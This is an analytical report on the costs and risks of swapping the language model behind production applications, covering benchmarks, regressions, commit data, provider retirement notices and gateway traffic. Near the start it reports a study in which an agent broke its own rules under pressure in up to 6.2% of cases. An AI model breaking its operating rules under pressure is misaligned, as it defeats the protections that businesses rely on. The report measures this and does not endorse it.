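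*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) measured how often one agent followed its rules under pressure when it ran on three different models. It complied in 97.1% of cases on Gemma, 94.5% on DeepSeek and 93.8% on GLM. The difference between Gemma and GLM is only 3.3 points (95% interval 0.7 to 6.2), but the agent broke its rules more than twice as often on GLM, in 6.2% of cases compared with 2.9%. The rate of violations would matter more than the rate of compliance to a shop that relied on one of those rules to protect payments.

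### Refusals and unanswered questions

Claude Fable 5 has safety classifiers, programs that can block replies they classify as dangerous. In its *migration guide* for the model, Anthropic tells customers to plan for a new kind of response, marked "refusal". The shop's parser would find no decision in such a reply, so the harness has to detect the mark and pass the case to staff. LiteLLM describes a setup in which the older Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests about cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic says flagged requests occur in under 5% of sessions. A company using that setup would have to test its application with both models.

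According to gentic.news, an old prompt may now trigger a refusal on Fable 5 if it tells the model to show its reasoning in the reply. Engineers used to add that instruction to improve answers or make them easier to check.

In applications that let the model say it cannot answer, switching models can subtly change how often it does so. On Verint's internal test set, the old model said it could not answer 11.7% of the questions, while the rates for the candidate replacements ranged from 1.1% to 11.7%. Amazon's Nova Lite gave this response less often than the old model on the internal set (4.3%) but more often on a public one (10.5% against 5.5%).

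Kili Technology's *Kimi K3's benchmarks and hallucinations* reports that accuracy on a test of factual knowledge rose from 33% with K2.6 to 46% with K3, while the "hallucination rate" rose from 39% to 51%. That rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model either got wrong or left unanswered. As a share of all questions, wrong answers rose only from about 26% to 28%, while unanswered questions fell from about 41% to 26%. This would be an improvement in a quiz, but in a system that sends unanswered questions to an expert, the experts would see far fewer cases and slightly more wrong answers would reach customers.

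Refusals can matter even when models are equally skilled. Latitude's *I added an open weights model to my coding benchmark* describes an earlier test of five models on 410 coding tasks. All five fixed every bug when they had a test suite to check their work against. They differed in cost and speed, and one stood out for its refusals.

### The same model in different harnesses

Harness experiments hold the model fixed and change the software around it (the harness), which is the reverse of a model swap. They are still relevant to swaps because they show whether a harness that suits one model also suits another.

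Marshall illustrates the effect on cost with a test in which Kimi K3 passed 63.3%. The figure matches Runta's *FrontierHarness Eval*, by a company that sells infrastructure for running agents. Runta ran K3 in nine harnesses, one of them in four versions, which made 12 set-ups with 30 software tasks each. Two set-ups passed 63.3%, or 19 tasks:

| Set-up | Pass rate | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|
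| Codex | 66.7% | $3.47 |
| Claude Code | 63.3% | $18.34 |
| DeepSeek Harness, "Creator" version | 63.3% | $3.28 |
| Pi | 60.0% | $2.43 |
| Exo Harness | 53.3% | $1.05 |
| OpenCode | 50.0% | $3.24 |

The other six set-ups passed between 50% and 60%. The best and worst set-ups were five tasks apart, and the usual 95% confidence interval around 19 out of 30 is plus or minus 17 percentage points. The pass rates are therefore weak evidence of which harness is better.

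The difference in cost is much larger, but the exact amounts are doubtful. Announcing the results, Dai (2026) described the range from $1.05 to $18.34 as cost per pass, while Runta's results page labels it cost per task. The page also gives Claude Code's median cost for a successful task as $0.29, which is hard to reconcile with a median of $18.34 when 19 of the 30 tasks succeeded. In Dai's clearest example, K3 fixed the same bug in both harnesses, taking 90 turns and $2.50 in Pi and 381 turns and $64.36 in Claude Code.

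In a separate test, reported in *8 Best AI Agent Harnesses in 2026*, Dash (2026) ran K3 in eight harnesses on 25 tasks. Pass rates differed by 20 points, again five tasks, according to the summary in *Kimi K3 Agent Harness Benchmark* (2026).

To separate such differences from chance, Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses and also repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as rerunning an unchanged set-up. Averaged over the models, no harness was better than another on these tasks. In *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost*, VentureBeat's report on the study, Dickson (2026) took the results as a warning against choosing coding agents based on small differences from single runs. *HarnessTax* (2026), on work at the University of California, Berkeley, reports a similar pattern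 in 21 combinations of model and harness. Success rates varied little, while the cost of equally good results differed by up to five times.

Some pairings work well or badly in ways these averages don't show. Liu and Han's data include a real model update, from DeepSeek-V4-Flash to its replacement, V4.1-Flash. The table gives both results where they repeated a run.

| Harness | Tasks solved by the old model, of 45 | Tasks solved by the new model, of 45 |
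|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 21 and 23 | 24 and 23 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 22 | 21 and 20 |
| OpenCode | 19 | 27 and 27 |

Three companies could have made this update and formed different opinions of the new model. The OpenCode user would have seen it complete eight more tasks than the old model, and the mini-SWE-agent user would have seen it complete one or two fewer. The changes in the first two rows are small enough to be due to chance. The gain in OpenCode is probably real, though it is based on one run of the old model.

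In November, Runta examined whether a company that switches models should also switch harnesses. *Introducing FrontierHarness Eval v1.1* covers 22 set-ups, five models and 62 tasks, with four attempts at each task. The harness with the best value was different for every model, and Codex ranked first on cost per task with GLM-5.3 but 16th with Kimi K3. Runta concludes that companies should consider switching both. However, only the choice of Codex for GLM-5.3 was reliable. When Runta redrew the set of tasks at random thousands of times, the winners for the other four models came first in 25% to 53% of the draws.

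In the same data, differences between models accounted for 92.8% of the variation in cost, measured on a logarithmic scale. Differences between harnesses accounted for 2.3%, and the match between a particular model and a particular harness accounted for the remaining 4.9%. A company that changes models should therefore expect most of the change in its bill to come from the model. The match is still worth checking, because with the same model, the most expensive harness cost between 1.8 and 5 times as much as the cheapest.

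Some of the waste comes from ordinary bugs. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) ran Kimi K3 in five harnesses, several of which started tasks in the wrong Python environment, so the model hit import errors and retried repeatedly. Other waste occurred across harnesses. For example, K3 tended to write out a remembered version of a project's real fix and later abandon it. Repairing the harness would fix only the first problem. How carefully engineers connect the parts can matter even more. Liu and Han cite a test by Zheng and colleagues (2026) in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

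Fine-tuning can fit a model much more closely to one harness. Liu and Han also cite Thangarajah and colleagues (2026), who studied models fine-tuned on records of work in a single harness. These models lost up to 29 points when moved to another harness, while models without that training varied far less. A company that replaces its model loses all of its fine-tuning, because the fine-tuning changed only the numbers inside the old model. PayPal now fine-tunes less, partly because it has to repeat the work for each new model.

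### A better average with new failures

Suppose the shop's evaluation set has grown to 500 refund requests. The old model passes 450 of them and the new one passes 460, so accuracy rises from 90% to 92%. The engineers then compare the two models case by case:

| | New model passes | New model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old model passed | 425 | 25 |
| Old model failed | 35 | 15 |

The new model fixes 35 old failures and introduces 25 new ones, for a net gain of ten. The regression rate, the share of all cases that newly fail, is 25 / 500, or 5%. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call a newly failing case a "negative flip" and divide by the number of cases the old model got right, which would make the rate 25 / 450, or 5.6%.

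Users notice the 25 new failures more than the 35 improvements because they have adapted to the old model. The shop's staff already know which requests the assistant gets wrong and check those by hand, so they may not notice an improvement for weeks, but nobody checks the requests that have always worked. The 25 failures may also involve similar requests. If they all concern glassware broken in transit, one supplier's customers would see the assistant fail repeatedly even though its average performance had improved.

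Sheng and Lu found many such cases in real updates of small open models. In the five updates between models of comparable strength, average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 points, but each new model failed at least 8% of the problems that the old one had solved on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, one old model correctly answered "blue whale", but its successor answered "howler monkey". The researchers used a setting in which each model always gives the same answer, so these failures were not random variation between runs.

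Production systems seldom run so predictably. In the shop's example, 60 of the 500 outcomes (12%) changed, about the same share as when Liu and Han reran the same model on their hardest tasks. Short refund decisions should vary less than long coding jobs, and the engineers can check this by running the old model twice before it is retired. The gain of ten cases could also be due to chance, since two equally good models would produce a split at least as uneven as 35 to 25 about one time in four.

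Sheng and Lu tried predicting which requests would go wrong on the new model and sending the riskiest 10% back to the old one. Of three examples they describe, only one showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points. The best warning signal varied with the task and the update, and many signals depend on the model's internal numbers, which providers of closed models do not supply. The method also requires access to the old model, so it cannot be used after that model is retired.

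*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes the simpler precaution of an evaluation set that includes past failures. The set checks for broken requirements, such as a new factual error or a leak of private data, but allows the wording to differ.

A regression count still gives little idea of how long the repair will take. The shop's 25 new failures might share one cause that an engineer can fix with a sentence in the prompt, or they might have 25 causes. The shop might also decide that 92% is good enough and repair nothing. The experiments measured failures, tokens and dollars, but not the time it takes to fix a production system. Their results can explain why a swap needs work, but cannot confirm that the work takes weeks.

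## What code changes show about the size of a model replacement

Open-source projects keep a public record of every edit to their code, so researchers can measure how much code programmers changed when they replaced a model. For *When the Model Retires*, Kim, a researcher at Myongji University in Seoul, collected several thousand of these changes from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Most were a few lines long, which seems to contradict a survey in which 70% of respondents reported weeks of work.

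The study counts commits, which are groups of edits that a programmer saves together with a short message. For example, Feldman's *Remove deprecated Gemini 3 Pro Preview (#50503)* took a retired Google model off the list that the code editor Zed offers its users. It also updated the documentation and test files that mentioned the model, and kept the old name as an alias so that users who had chosen the old model now get its replacement.

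### How Kim found and checked the migrations

Kim searched GitHub's commit messages for 22 phrases that combined the names of retired models with words such as "deprecated" and "migrate". The search covered 2024 to September 2026 and returned 22,555 commits from 17,703 projects. GitHub limits the results of each search, so the data for the busiest months are incomplete.

Many of these commits only mentioned a model. Kim therefore compiled a list of 46 official retirements from the pages of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and kept a commit only if its message named one of the retired models and contained a verb such as "replace" or "remove". Another filter discarded commits that moved an application to a model on that list, for example from Gemini 1.5 Flash to Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google later retired as well. That filter removed a third of the candidates and left 5,139 commits. The results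 on timing and size come from the 3,933 of these in which the model had already shut down.

Two graduate researchers then labelled a sample of 300 commits without seeing each other's labels or the program's. They answered six questions about each commit, including whether it was a genuine migration, whether it repaired a broken application, and whether it involved an abstraction layer. They agreed closely on five of the six, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.89 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

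The two researchers judged only 62% of the commits to be genuine migrations. The others updated a list or a document, moved an application to the model instead of away from it, or had nothing to do with a migration. The genuine share differed by provider and was lower before a shutdown than after. Kim corrected for this by weighting each group of commits by its genuine share in the sample. If half of a group was genuine, each of its commits counted as half. For the size of the edits, Kim mostly used the unweighted data and compared them with 181 migrations that the two researchers had confirmed.

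### How much code changed

Kim sorted the applications by what appeared in the edited code. Those with tool calls counted as agents, and those with code for searching stored documents counted as retrieval applications. Kim counted those with neither as prompt-only.

| Type of application | Share of commits | Median files changed | Median lines added | Committed after the shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
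| Prompt-only | 78% | 2 | 6 | 73% |
| Agent | 13% | 5 | 63 | 72% |
| Retrieval | 8% | 7 | 155 | 58% |
| Fine-tuned | 2% | 14 | 693 | 65% |

Kim attributes the size of the fine-tuned changes to the loss of the old model's training. That row is based on only 62 commits.

Some of the pattern in the table probably comes from how Kim sorted the applications. Suppose the kitchenware shop's engineer changed only the model's name in the refund assistant. Her edit would contain no tool calls, so the assistant would count as prompt-only even though it is an agent. A long edit is more likely to include a tool call, and so more likely to be placed in a heavier category.

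The confirmed migrations show the same gap between prompt-only applications and the others. The median change was two files and seven lines for prompt-only applications, compared with eight or nine files and 224 to 411 lines for the three heavier types. The heavier types' medians varied much more in the full data, from 63 to 693 lines. Probably only a few dozen of the confirmed migrations were in the heavier types, so it is doubtful whether retrieval applications need larger edits than agents.

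Of the commits, 94% edited source code and 6% changed only configuration or documentation files, while 26% of all commits changed the model's name in three or more files. Kim concludes that most programmers write the name directly into their code. Kim likely overestimates how many do, because programmers often keep such settings outside the shared code, where changing them leaves no commit.

Replacing a model sometimes required more than changing its name in the code. In 7.5% of the commits, the message mentioned a changed parameter, such as a temperature setting that the new model rejected. Another 8% modified prompts.

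### Whether an abstraction layer helps

An abstraction layer is code that hides from the rest of an application which model is in use. It can be a gateway such as LiteLLM or a short table of model names in the project's own code.

Few projects in the study already sent their requests through an abstraction layer. They accounted for about 3% of the commits, or 7% in the confirmed sample. Another 4% of commits added a layer during the migration, which took changes to a median of six files and 164 lines. The remaining 93% neither used a layer nor added one.

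Kim writes that an existing layer "shrinks the fix", but migrations with an existing layer changed a median of four files and added a median of 20 lines, compared with two files and eight lines in projects without one. This doesn't show that layers make migrations harder, because projects with a layer may be larger. A fair test would compare applications of similar type and size. It would also have to include swaps that left no commit, such as when an engineer edited an entry in a gateway's dashboard, because a layer saves the most work in these cases.

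The layers did not make migrations earlier either. In projects that already had a layer, 70% of migrations came after the shutdown, compared with 72% in projects without one. A layer makes the model easier to change, but someone still has to know that the change is due.

### Late migrations and the length of notice

After weighting, Kim estimates that 82% of the migrations came after the provider had shut the model down (95% interval 79% to 84%). The median migration came 39 days after the shutdown. Of the migrations that came after the shutdown, 9% came within a week of it and 55% within three months.

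Kim's abstract says these applications had already started to fail, which is more than the labels support. Of the genuine migrations after a shutdown, the two researchers classed 40% as repairs of a broken application. Another 45% looked like planned changes whose messages mentioned no failure, and 14% cleaned up model lists. By that count, roughly a third of all the migrations were known repairs.

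In 8% of the genuine migrations, however, the application had failed silently because its error-handling code turned the error from the missing model into what looked like a normal result. One application that identified breeds always returned "Golden Retriever".

Experience did not make projects more likely to migrate on time. Among 85 projects that went through at least two retirements, 73% of migrations were late the first time, and the same share were late afterwards. In later retirements, the median fix came 22 days after the shutdown, compared with 45 days in the first.

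Longer notice seems to reduce late migrations. When OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, only 13% of the migrations were late. In a regression on OpenAI's and Anthropic's retirements, the coefficient on the logarithm of the notice period was −1.36, so doubling the notice would multiply the odds of a late migration by about 0.39 (2^−1.36).

That estimate depends heavily on the Assistants API. Projects could not leave it by changing a model's name, so they may have planned more. For the other retirements, the unweighted late shares ranged from 79% to 98% with two to four months' notice and from 59% to 97% with about six to eight months. Those ranges still show an advantage for longer notice, but a much smaller one.

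### How providers retire models now

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialized versions, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster retirement. It may withdraw preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice and publishes the earliest possible retirement date for each current model. For Claude Fable 5.2, that date is 9 November 2027, a year after its release.

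Google used to publish only an "earliest" shutdown date for its generally available models, and sometimes postponed it. It now redirects requests for some retired models to their successors so the requests do not fail. It did this for a preview model in March 2026 and for two generally available models in October. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements, lists several more such redirects for December.

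| Model | Announced | Takes effect | Notice | Requests afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months | Fail |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months | Fail |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 days | Fail |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 29 days | Go to Gemini 3.8 Flash |
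| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 1 December 2026 | 15 December 2026 | 14 days | Go to Gemini 4 Carbon |

The notice period for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 is half of OpenAI's stated minimum for generally available models. One customer complained on OpenAI's developer forum in October that the shutdown came "without required notice".

Google gives its customers even less time. On 18 September it wrote that its Gemini 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and would stay available until further notice, but it deprecated two of them on 2 November. It released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October and will stop serving it two months later. These notice periods are about as long as the "few weeks or more" that most of VentureBeat's respondents needed for a swap. Even with Anthropic's 60 days' notice, a company whose swap takes more than a month has to start within the first few weeks.

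Automatic rerouting replaces the model without the customer editing anything, but the application can still break. According to Releasebot, the move from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash removes prefill and the temperature setting, and replaces the token budget for reasoning with a choice of levels. Gemini 4 Carbon accepts the same requests as Argon but can use more reasoning tokens on complex tasks, so Google advises customers to check their time limits. An engineer at the kitchenware shop might not learn of such a swap until refund decisions started to time out.

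Large companies often use models through a cloud service with its own retirement rules. Microsoft schedules a generally available model to retire 18 months after launch and reminds customers at least 60 days ahead. It automatically moves standard customers to a replacement. If they have turned this off, their requests fail from the retirement date. Customers who pay for reserved capacity must migrate themselves. On Google Cloud, requests for a retired model typically return an error. Amazon's Bedrock service gives customers six months' notice before retiring most newly launched models and 45 days' notice for the others, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle*.

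Retirement dates can therefore differ for the same model. Microsoft retired the August 2024 version of GPT-4o for standard customers on 31 March 2026 and moved them to GPT-5.1. OpenAI will keep the same GPT-4o version running on its own service until January 2027.

The recommended replacements also change. When OpenAI announced GPT-5's retirement, a company could have started testing GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's *Deprecations* still recommended in August. By mid-November, it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol instead. Microsoft names its official replacement only 90 to 120 days before a retirement, because an earlier choice might no longer be the best model by the time customers move.

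Sometimes the replacement itself is soon retired. In December 2025, Google's *Gemini deprecations* advised users of Gemini 2.0 Flash to move to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Users who followed that advice had their requests rerouted again on 1 December 2026. Others waited for the shutdown in June 2026, then followed Google's new advice and moved to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google replaced in October. In this case at least, the VentureBeat article was right that companies face the work "again and again".

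### Why a short edit can take weeks

Kim counted lines of code and VentureBeat asked about time, so a median of six lines does not refute the 70%. It suggests that when a replacement takes weeks, writing the code is rarely the reason. The difference could come from the kind of projects Kim studied, the kind of applications companies run, or work that commits don't record.

Open-source projects often owe their users less than a company owes its customers. The median delay in Kim's data was 39 days, and a business would be unlikely to leave its refund system broken for that long, so many of these projects were probably not production systems in the survey's sense. Kim mentions that some may not have been in active use. Popular projects presumably have more users, but they were late about as often as the others. After Kim excluded model lists and similar projects, the late share was between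 80% and 82% at every level of popularity. However, popularity on GitHub is a poor measure of how many people depend on a running application, and Kim does not report the size of the edits or the amount of testing by popularity. The data therefore give some support to the idea that these projects differ from company systems, but they can't show how much extra work a company's obligations create.

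Companies may also run more complex applications. Only 22% of the commits in Kim's study involved agents, retrieval or fine-tuning, and the respondents to a survey about coordinating agents probably have a larger share of such systems. This can't be confirmed from the study, which has no separate figures for companies. Even if every company application were an agent, the median edit would add 63 lines, which an engineer could write in a day or two. More complex applications would explain weeks of work only if they also took much longer to test and adjust.

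Another difference is that most projects in the study stayed with the same provider. Of the commits that named a new model, only 8% switched providers and 16% added a second provider. Most of the rest moved to the retired model's official successor, which should require fewer interface changes. VentureBeat didn't ask where its respondents' new models came from. If many respondents changed providers, their edits were probably larger than those in Kim's data.

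The most convincing explanation is that a line count leaves out some of the work. An engineer can run 400 test cases on three candidate models without changing a file. She may try fifteen versions of a prompt and save one, or find that none is clearly better than the old prompt, as Verint's team did with one of its new models.

A commit may also contain only part of the repair. If the shop's engineer changed the model and corrected the prompt a week later, she might describe the second commit as "make refund explanations shorter" without mentioning the old model. Kim's search would then find only the first commit.

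Providers expect customers to do this testing. OpenAI advises them to run representative requests on both models and compare the answers, speed and cost before switching. *A practical, enterprise‑grade approach to model upgrades* (Nagvekar, 2026), published on Microsoft's community site, describes upgrades as a continuing process in which customers evaluate, migrate and validate their applications before each deadline.

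In Kim's data, 16% of the migrations touched a test file and 11% added a check or a line of evaluation code. Only 4.5% of the messages mentioned an evaluation or regression suite. Kim infers that most projects changed models without measuring the effect. Some may have run existing tests, which the data would not show. But if the inference is right, many of these migrations were quick partly because nobody checked the results carefully.

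Line counts can also make a migration look larger than it was. An AI coding assistant was credited as co-author in 43% of the matched commits, and such a tool can write 155 lines in minutes. Neither Kim nor VentureBeat recorded editing and testing hours separately, so the evidence supports testing as a reason for the gap but doesn't show how many of the weeks went to testing.

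## How quickly usage moves to new models

On 12 November 2026, the day VentureBeat published its survey results, the technology site TechRadar published a very different account, *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026). It reported that AI models have a half-life of six weeks on Vercel's gateway, where most traffic runs on models less than two months old. Vercel sells web hosting and the gateway, so it benefits from evidence that models go out of date quickly.

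Traffic can have a half-life of six weeks even if few applications change models. If companies did replace the model in each application every six weeks, many of VentureBeat's respondents would barely finish one swap before starting the next.

### What a six-week half-life could mean

A half-life is the time it takes a quantity to fall by half. Suppose a model handles 100 billion tokens a week at its peak. With a half-life of six weeks, its weekly usage *t* weeks later is

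100 billion × (1/2)^(*t*/6)

That gives 50 billion tokens after six weeks, 25 billion after twelve and about 0.25 billion after a year.

TechRadar's headline doesn't specify what halves, which could be a model's tokens, requests, customers or share of all traffic. Vercel could also mean the age of the models in use, so that half of the traffic goes to models released in the past six weeks. The headline's two figures are consistent either way. If each model's usage peaked on its release day and then halved every six weeks, with new models making up the loss, about 63% of traffic would go to models less than two months old.

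Vercel's July report, *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), measures volume in tokens sent through the gateway. If the half-life also counts tokens, it mainly describes the heaviest users. If it also refers to a share of traffic, growth alone would explain part of the decline. The gateway's volume grew 29% in June. At that pace, a model whose customers all stayed and sent as many tokens as before would still lose half its share in less than three months, about half as fast as with a six-week half-life.

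OpenRouter's traffic has grown even faster. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), the gateway handled 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026. Its traffic doubled about every nine weeks on average, so a model that kept all its customers, with no change in their usage, would have lost half its share about every nine weeks.

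### Three ways to lose half the traffic

Imagine a gateway with 100 applications that together send 100 billion tokens a week to one model. Six weeks after a new model comes out, the old one has half of the traffic. At least three different histories could lead to this result:

| What happened | Old model, tokens per week | New model, tokens per week | Original applications that swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
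| New applications chose the new model | 100 billion | 100 billion | 0 of 100 |
| Half of the equally large applications swapped | 50 billion | 50 billion | 50 of 100 |
| One large coding tool swapped | 50 billion | 50 billion | 1 of 100 |

Companies replaced models quickly only in the second history. In the third, the coding tool sent as many tokens as the other 99 applications combined.

Most of the early usage of GLM 5.2 can't have come from users of older GLM models switching at their existing level of use, although Vercel presents it in its July report as a very fast migration within one family. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM 5.2 on 16 June, and the model handled 76% of the GLM family's tokens for the whole month. The older models handled the other 24%, so they handled at most that share of the month's tokens before 16 June. If all their users had switched that day and kept their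 daily usage constant, GLM 5.2 would have received about the same amount in the second half of the month. At least 52 of its 76 percentage points, or about two thirds, must have come from customers of other models, new applications or heavier use by existing customers.

Vercel also reports that GLM 5.2's customer count grew far faster than its token usage in those two weeks, which suggests that many customers were only trying it. In its first four days, Claude Fable 5 received 22 requests for every 100 sent to Claude Opus 4.8. Some of the requests to Fable 5 probably came from engineers running tests, and the ratio doesn't show whether use of Opus 4.8 fell. *Jev is the fastest-adopted model in AI Gateway history*, Vercel's announcement of a September launch, measures adoption as the share of teams that used a model within 24 hours, so a team that sends one test request counts the same as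 one that moves its whole application.

Large applications can also move some traffic to a new model without fully replacing an old one. Vercel's May *AI Gateway production index* found that high-volume workloads used more than 30 models on average. A forum copy of the June edition, Host Hunters' *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026), reports that most applications with at least a million requests used 11 or more models, while most of the smallest used one. An application with 30 models can send a tenth of its requests to a new one and leave the rest on the models it already uses.

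### Whose traffic the gateways see

Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, distinguishes marketplaces such as OpenRouter, public gateways such as Vercel's, and gateways that companies run behind their own firewalls. Vercel's and OpenRouter's figures would normally exclude traffic through a bank's internal gateway and requests that a company sends directly to OpenAI or through its own cloud account. People who sign up for a service with hundreds of models probably also expect to change models more often than other customers do.

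In June, applications sold to businesses accounted for 46% of the tokens in Vercel's traffic and 60% of the spending, while consumer applications accounted for 43% of the tokens and 26% of the spending. Back-office agents, whose work is most like a refund assistant's, accounted for only 5% of the tokens but 14% of the spending.

OpenRouter serves individual developers as well as companies. Its report covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens from December 2025 to November 2026. The payments company Stripe bought OpenRouter in November and published the report on 8 December, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter finds AI agents drive most token use on its platform* (2026). OpenRouter earns money when customers buy access to models through it, so it also benefits if they want to try many models.

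Agents use most of the tokens on OpenRouter. OpenRouter scores each API key, the code that identifies a customer's software, on seven signals, such as how often it calls tools and how quickly one request follows another. In November, keys that behaved like agents accounted for 79% of the tokens but only 21% of the requests. In October, their average request contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for keys that behaved like a person typing.

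Suppose the kitchenware shop's refund assistant handles 400 cases a day and uses 10,000 tokens on each, or four million a day. An average agent on OpenRouter would use that many in 46 requests, which would take less than seven minutes at the typical gap of 8.5 seconds between requests. A developer who moves one busy coding agent to a new model can therefore shift more tokens than dozens of such shops use on their old models.

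Cheap models add to the effect. In June, open-weight models handled 29% of Vercel's tokens but accounted for less than 4% of spending, and only about one in eight enterprise customers used one in production. Kitson (2026) reported in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* that their share of tokens had reached 56% by August. A half-life weighted by spending or customers could be quite different from one weighted by tokens.

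Much of this traffic also goes to new models that are not the best available. In *Model Release Exhaustion*, the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) calculated that 84% of OpenRouter's tokens went to models below the state of the art. The six models that received most of those tokens delivered about 77% of the best models' performance at 2.5% of Fable 5's price. So users may move quickly to new models more because of low prices than because they need the strongest model.

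### Users who stay with an older model

The best evidence on loyalty comes from an earlier OpenRouter study, *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025), which covers more than 100 trillion tokens. OpenRouter produced it with Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had invested in the company. The study groups each model's users by the month they started using it and tracks how many still use it in later months.

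Using such data, *The AI Colander* (Tunguz, 2026) put the share of users who remained in the fifth month between the high single digits and about 40%. The highest shares were in "foundational cohorts", the study's term for groups of early users who stay with a model much longer than later users do.

If a group of users shrank by half every six weeks, in line with Vercel's figure, about 8% would remain after five months, which matches the bottom of Tunguz's range. A group that kept 40% of its users over the same period would have a half-life of about 16 weeks. Even 16 weeks probably understates how long established applications keep a model, because many users who leave early were only trying it. However, retention also counts people who have moved most of their work elsewhere but left one application on the old model.

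OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*, with data up to 7 December 2026, provides a more recent example. A model named DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, apparently an October update, handled 77.8 trillion tokens a week. The version without the date in its name still handled 13 trillion and ranked second among all models. Its traffic had fallen by only 3%, while the newer version's had fallen by 28%. The rankings don't show who sent those 13 trillion tokens, so they could come from many applications that stayed on the older version or from a few very large ones.

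The example also leaves unclear what counts as a new model. If Vercel counts a dated update as a separate model, traffic from customers who move from one version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to the next will count as going to a newer model, even though the move may require little work. The same would apply when a provider redirects requests from a retired model to its successor.

### What surveys of companies add

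*AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025) suggests that companies change their applications often. Cleanlab, whose software detects unreliable answers from AI systems, surveyed engineering and AI leaders for the report in August 2025. The results describe only the 95 of 1,837 respondents who had agents in production. Among regulated enterprises, 70% updated their "AI agent stack" at least every three months, compared with 41% of unregulated ones.

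The stack includes the model and the frameworks, interfaces and infrastructure around it. Cleanlab's one detailed example is a respondent who moved from LangChain, a framework for building agents, to Microsoft's Azure within two months and then considered moving back. Many of these changes would not count as model swaps in VentureBeat's survey, which asked about companies that kept the surrounding application. Cleanlab also calls the same result an "update" in one place and a "rebuild" in another, and an update could be as small as a new version of a software library.

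The sample is also small. If half of the 95 respondents came from regulated enterprises, each group's percentage would have a margin of error of 13 or 14 points. The difference between the groups would still be larger than chance would usually produce, but it is hard to explain. One might expect regulated companies to change their systems less often, unless new controls and audit requirements account for many of the updates.

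Spending figures are less informative about individual applications. According to Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) report on enterprise AI, Anthropic's share of enterprise spending on model APIs rose from 40% to 55% in a year, while Google's fell from 21% to 9%. Menlo Ventures is a venture capital firm that has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter. Total enterprise spending on AI grew 5.4 times over the same period. If API spending grew equally fast, Google's API revenue from these companies more than doubled (5.4 × 9/21 ≈ 2.3), so its share could have fallen this far without any company replacing a Google model.

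Menlo's figures also suggest that enterprises differ from the gateways' customers. Menlo puts open-source models at 19% of enterprise usage, compared with the 56% that Vercel recorded for open-weight models in August and the 73% that OpenRouter recorded in the week of 9 November. The three publishers may define usage differently, but the gap is a good reason not to assume that a typical company's applications follow the gateways' traffic.

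### How long applications keep a model

VentureBeat's own results allow a rough estimate. In its survey, 47% of respondents reported a swap in the previous 12 months and 53% did not. If each company had the same chance of a swap every week, its half-life *h* in weeks would satisfy

(1/2)^(52/*h*) = 0.53

This gives a half-life of about 57 weeks, more than nine times Vercel's figure. If the half-life were six weeks, only about one company in 400 would have gone a year without a swap.

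The estimate is crude. Some companies may not have had a production system for the whole year, and if the true share was 57% because some easy swaps went unnoticed, the half-life would be about 43 weeks. A company with five applications can report a swap after changing only one, so a typical application may keep its model for longer than 57 weeks. Some companies also switch only because their old model is retired.

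The two findings are therefore compatible if most of the fast-moving traffic comes from new applications, coding tools and individual developers. A team starting a project has no old prompt to adapt and can choose a recent model. The maker of a coding tool adapts its prompts once for all its users. An established refund assistant may run on the same model until its owners see a good reason to replace it. The growth in traffic and the GLM figures support this explanation, but they don't show how many established applications on the gateways also moved.

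A gateway could find out by following each application over time. It would count how many of the applications that relied on an old model in the month before the model's successor came out sent at least 90% of their requests to another model after six weeks, three months and a year. Each application would count once, whatever its size. If half of them had moved within six weeks, fast swaps would be common among the gateway's customers, and VentureBeat's respondents would look unusually slow. If most were still on the old model after six months, new and heavy users would explain Vercel's figure.

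Vercel can probably do this, since it already counts how many models each application uses. OpenRouter could follow API keys, but one key may serve several applications, and an old application would look new if an engineer created a new key for it during a swap.

The same records could show how much time passes between the first test requests to a new model and the point when it handles nearly all live requests, but not how much of that time engineers spent working on the swap.

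## Two documented migrations, step by step

Two software companies have published accounts of what their engineers did to replace a model. *Prompt Migration* describes how Tursio moved its search product between OpenAI models, and Casey and colleagues describe how Verint chose a successor to Claude 3 Haiku. Neither account covers the release to customers in any detail. GitLab, which sells software for writing and managing code, has published dated records of that stage.

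### Tursio's search product

Tursio's customers type questions about their company's data, such as "List employees having more than 5 tasks over last two months". The product turns each question into a database query made up of operators, such as a filter that keeps only the tasks from the last two months and a grouping that counts them for each employee. The model works out the operators from pieces of the question, and ordinary software runs the query.

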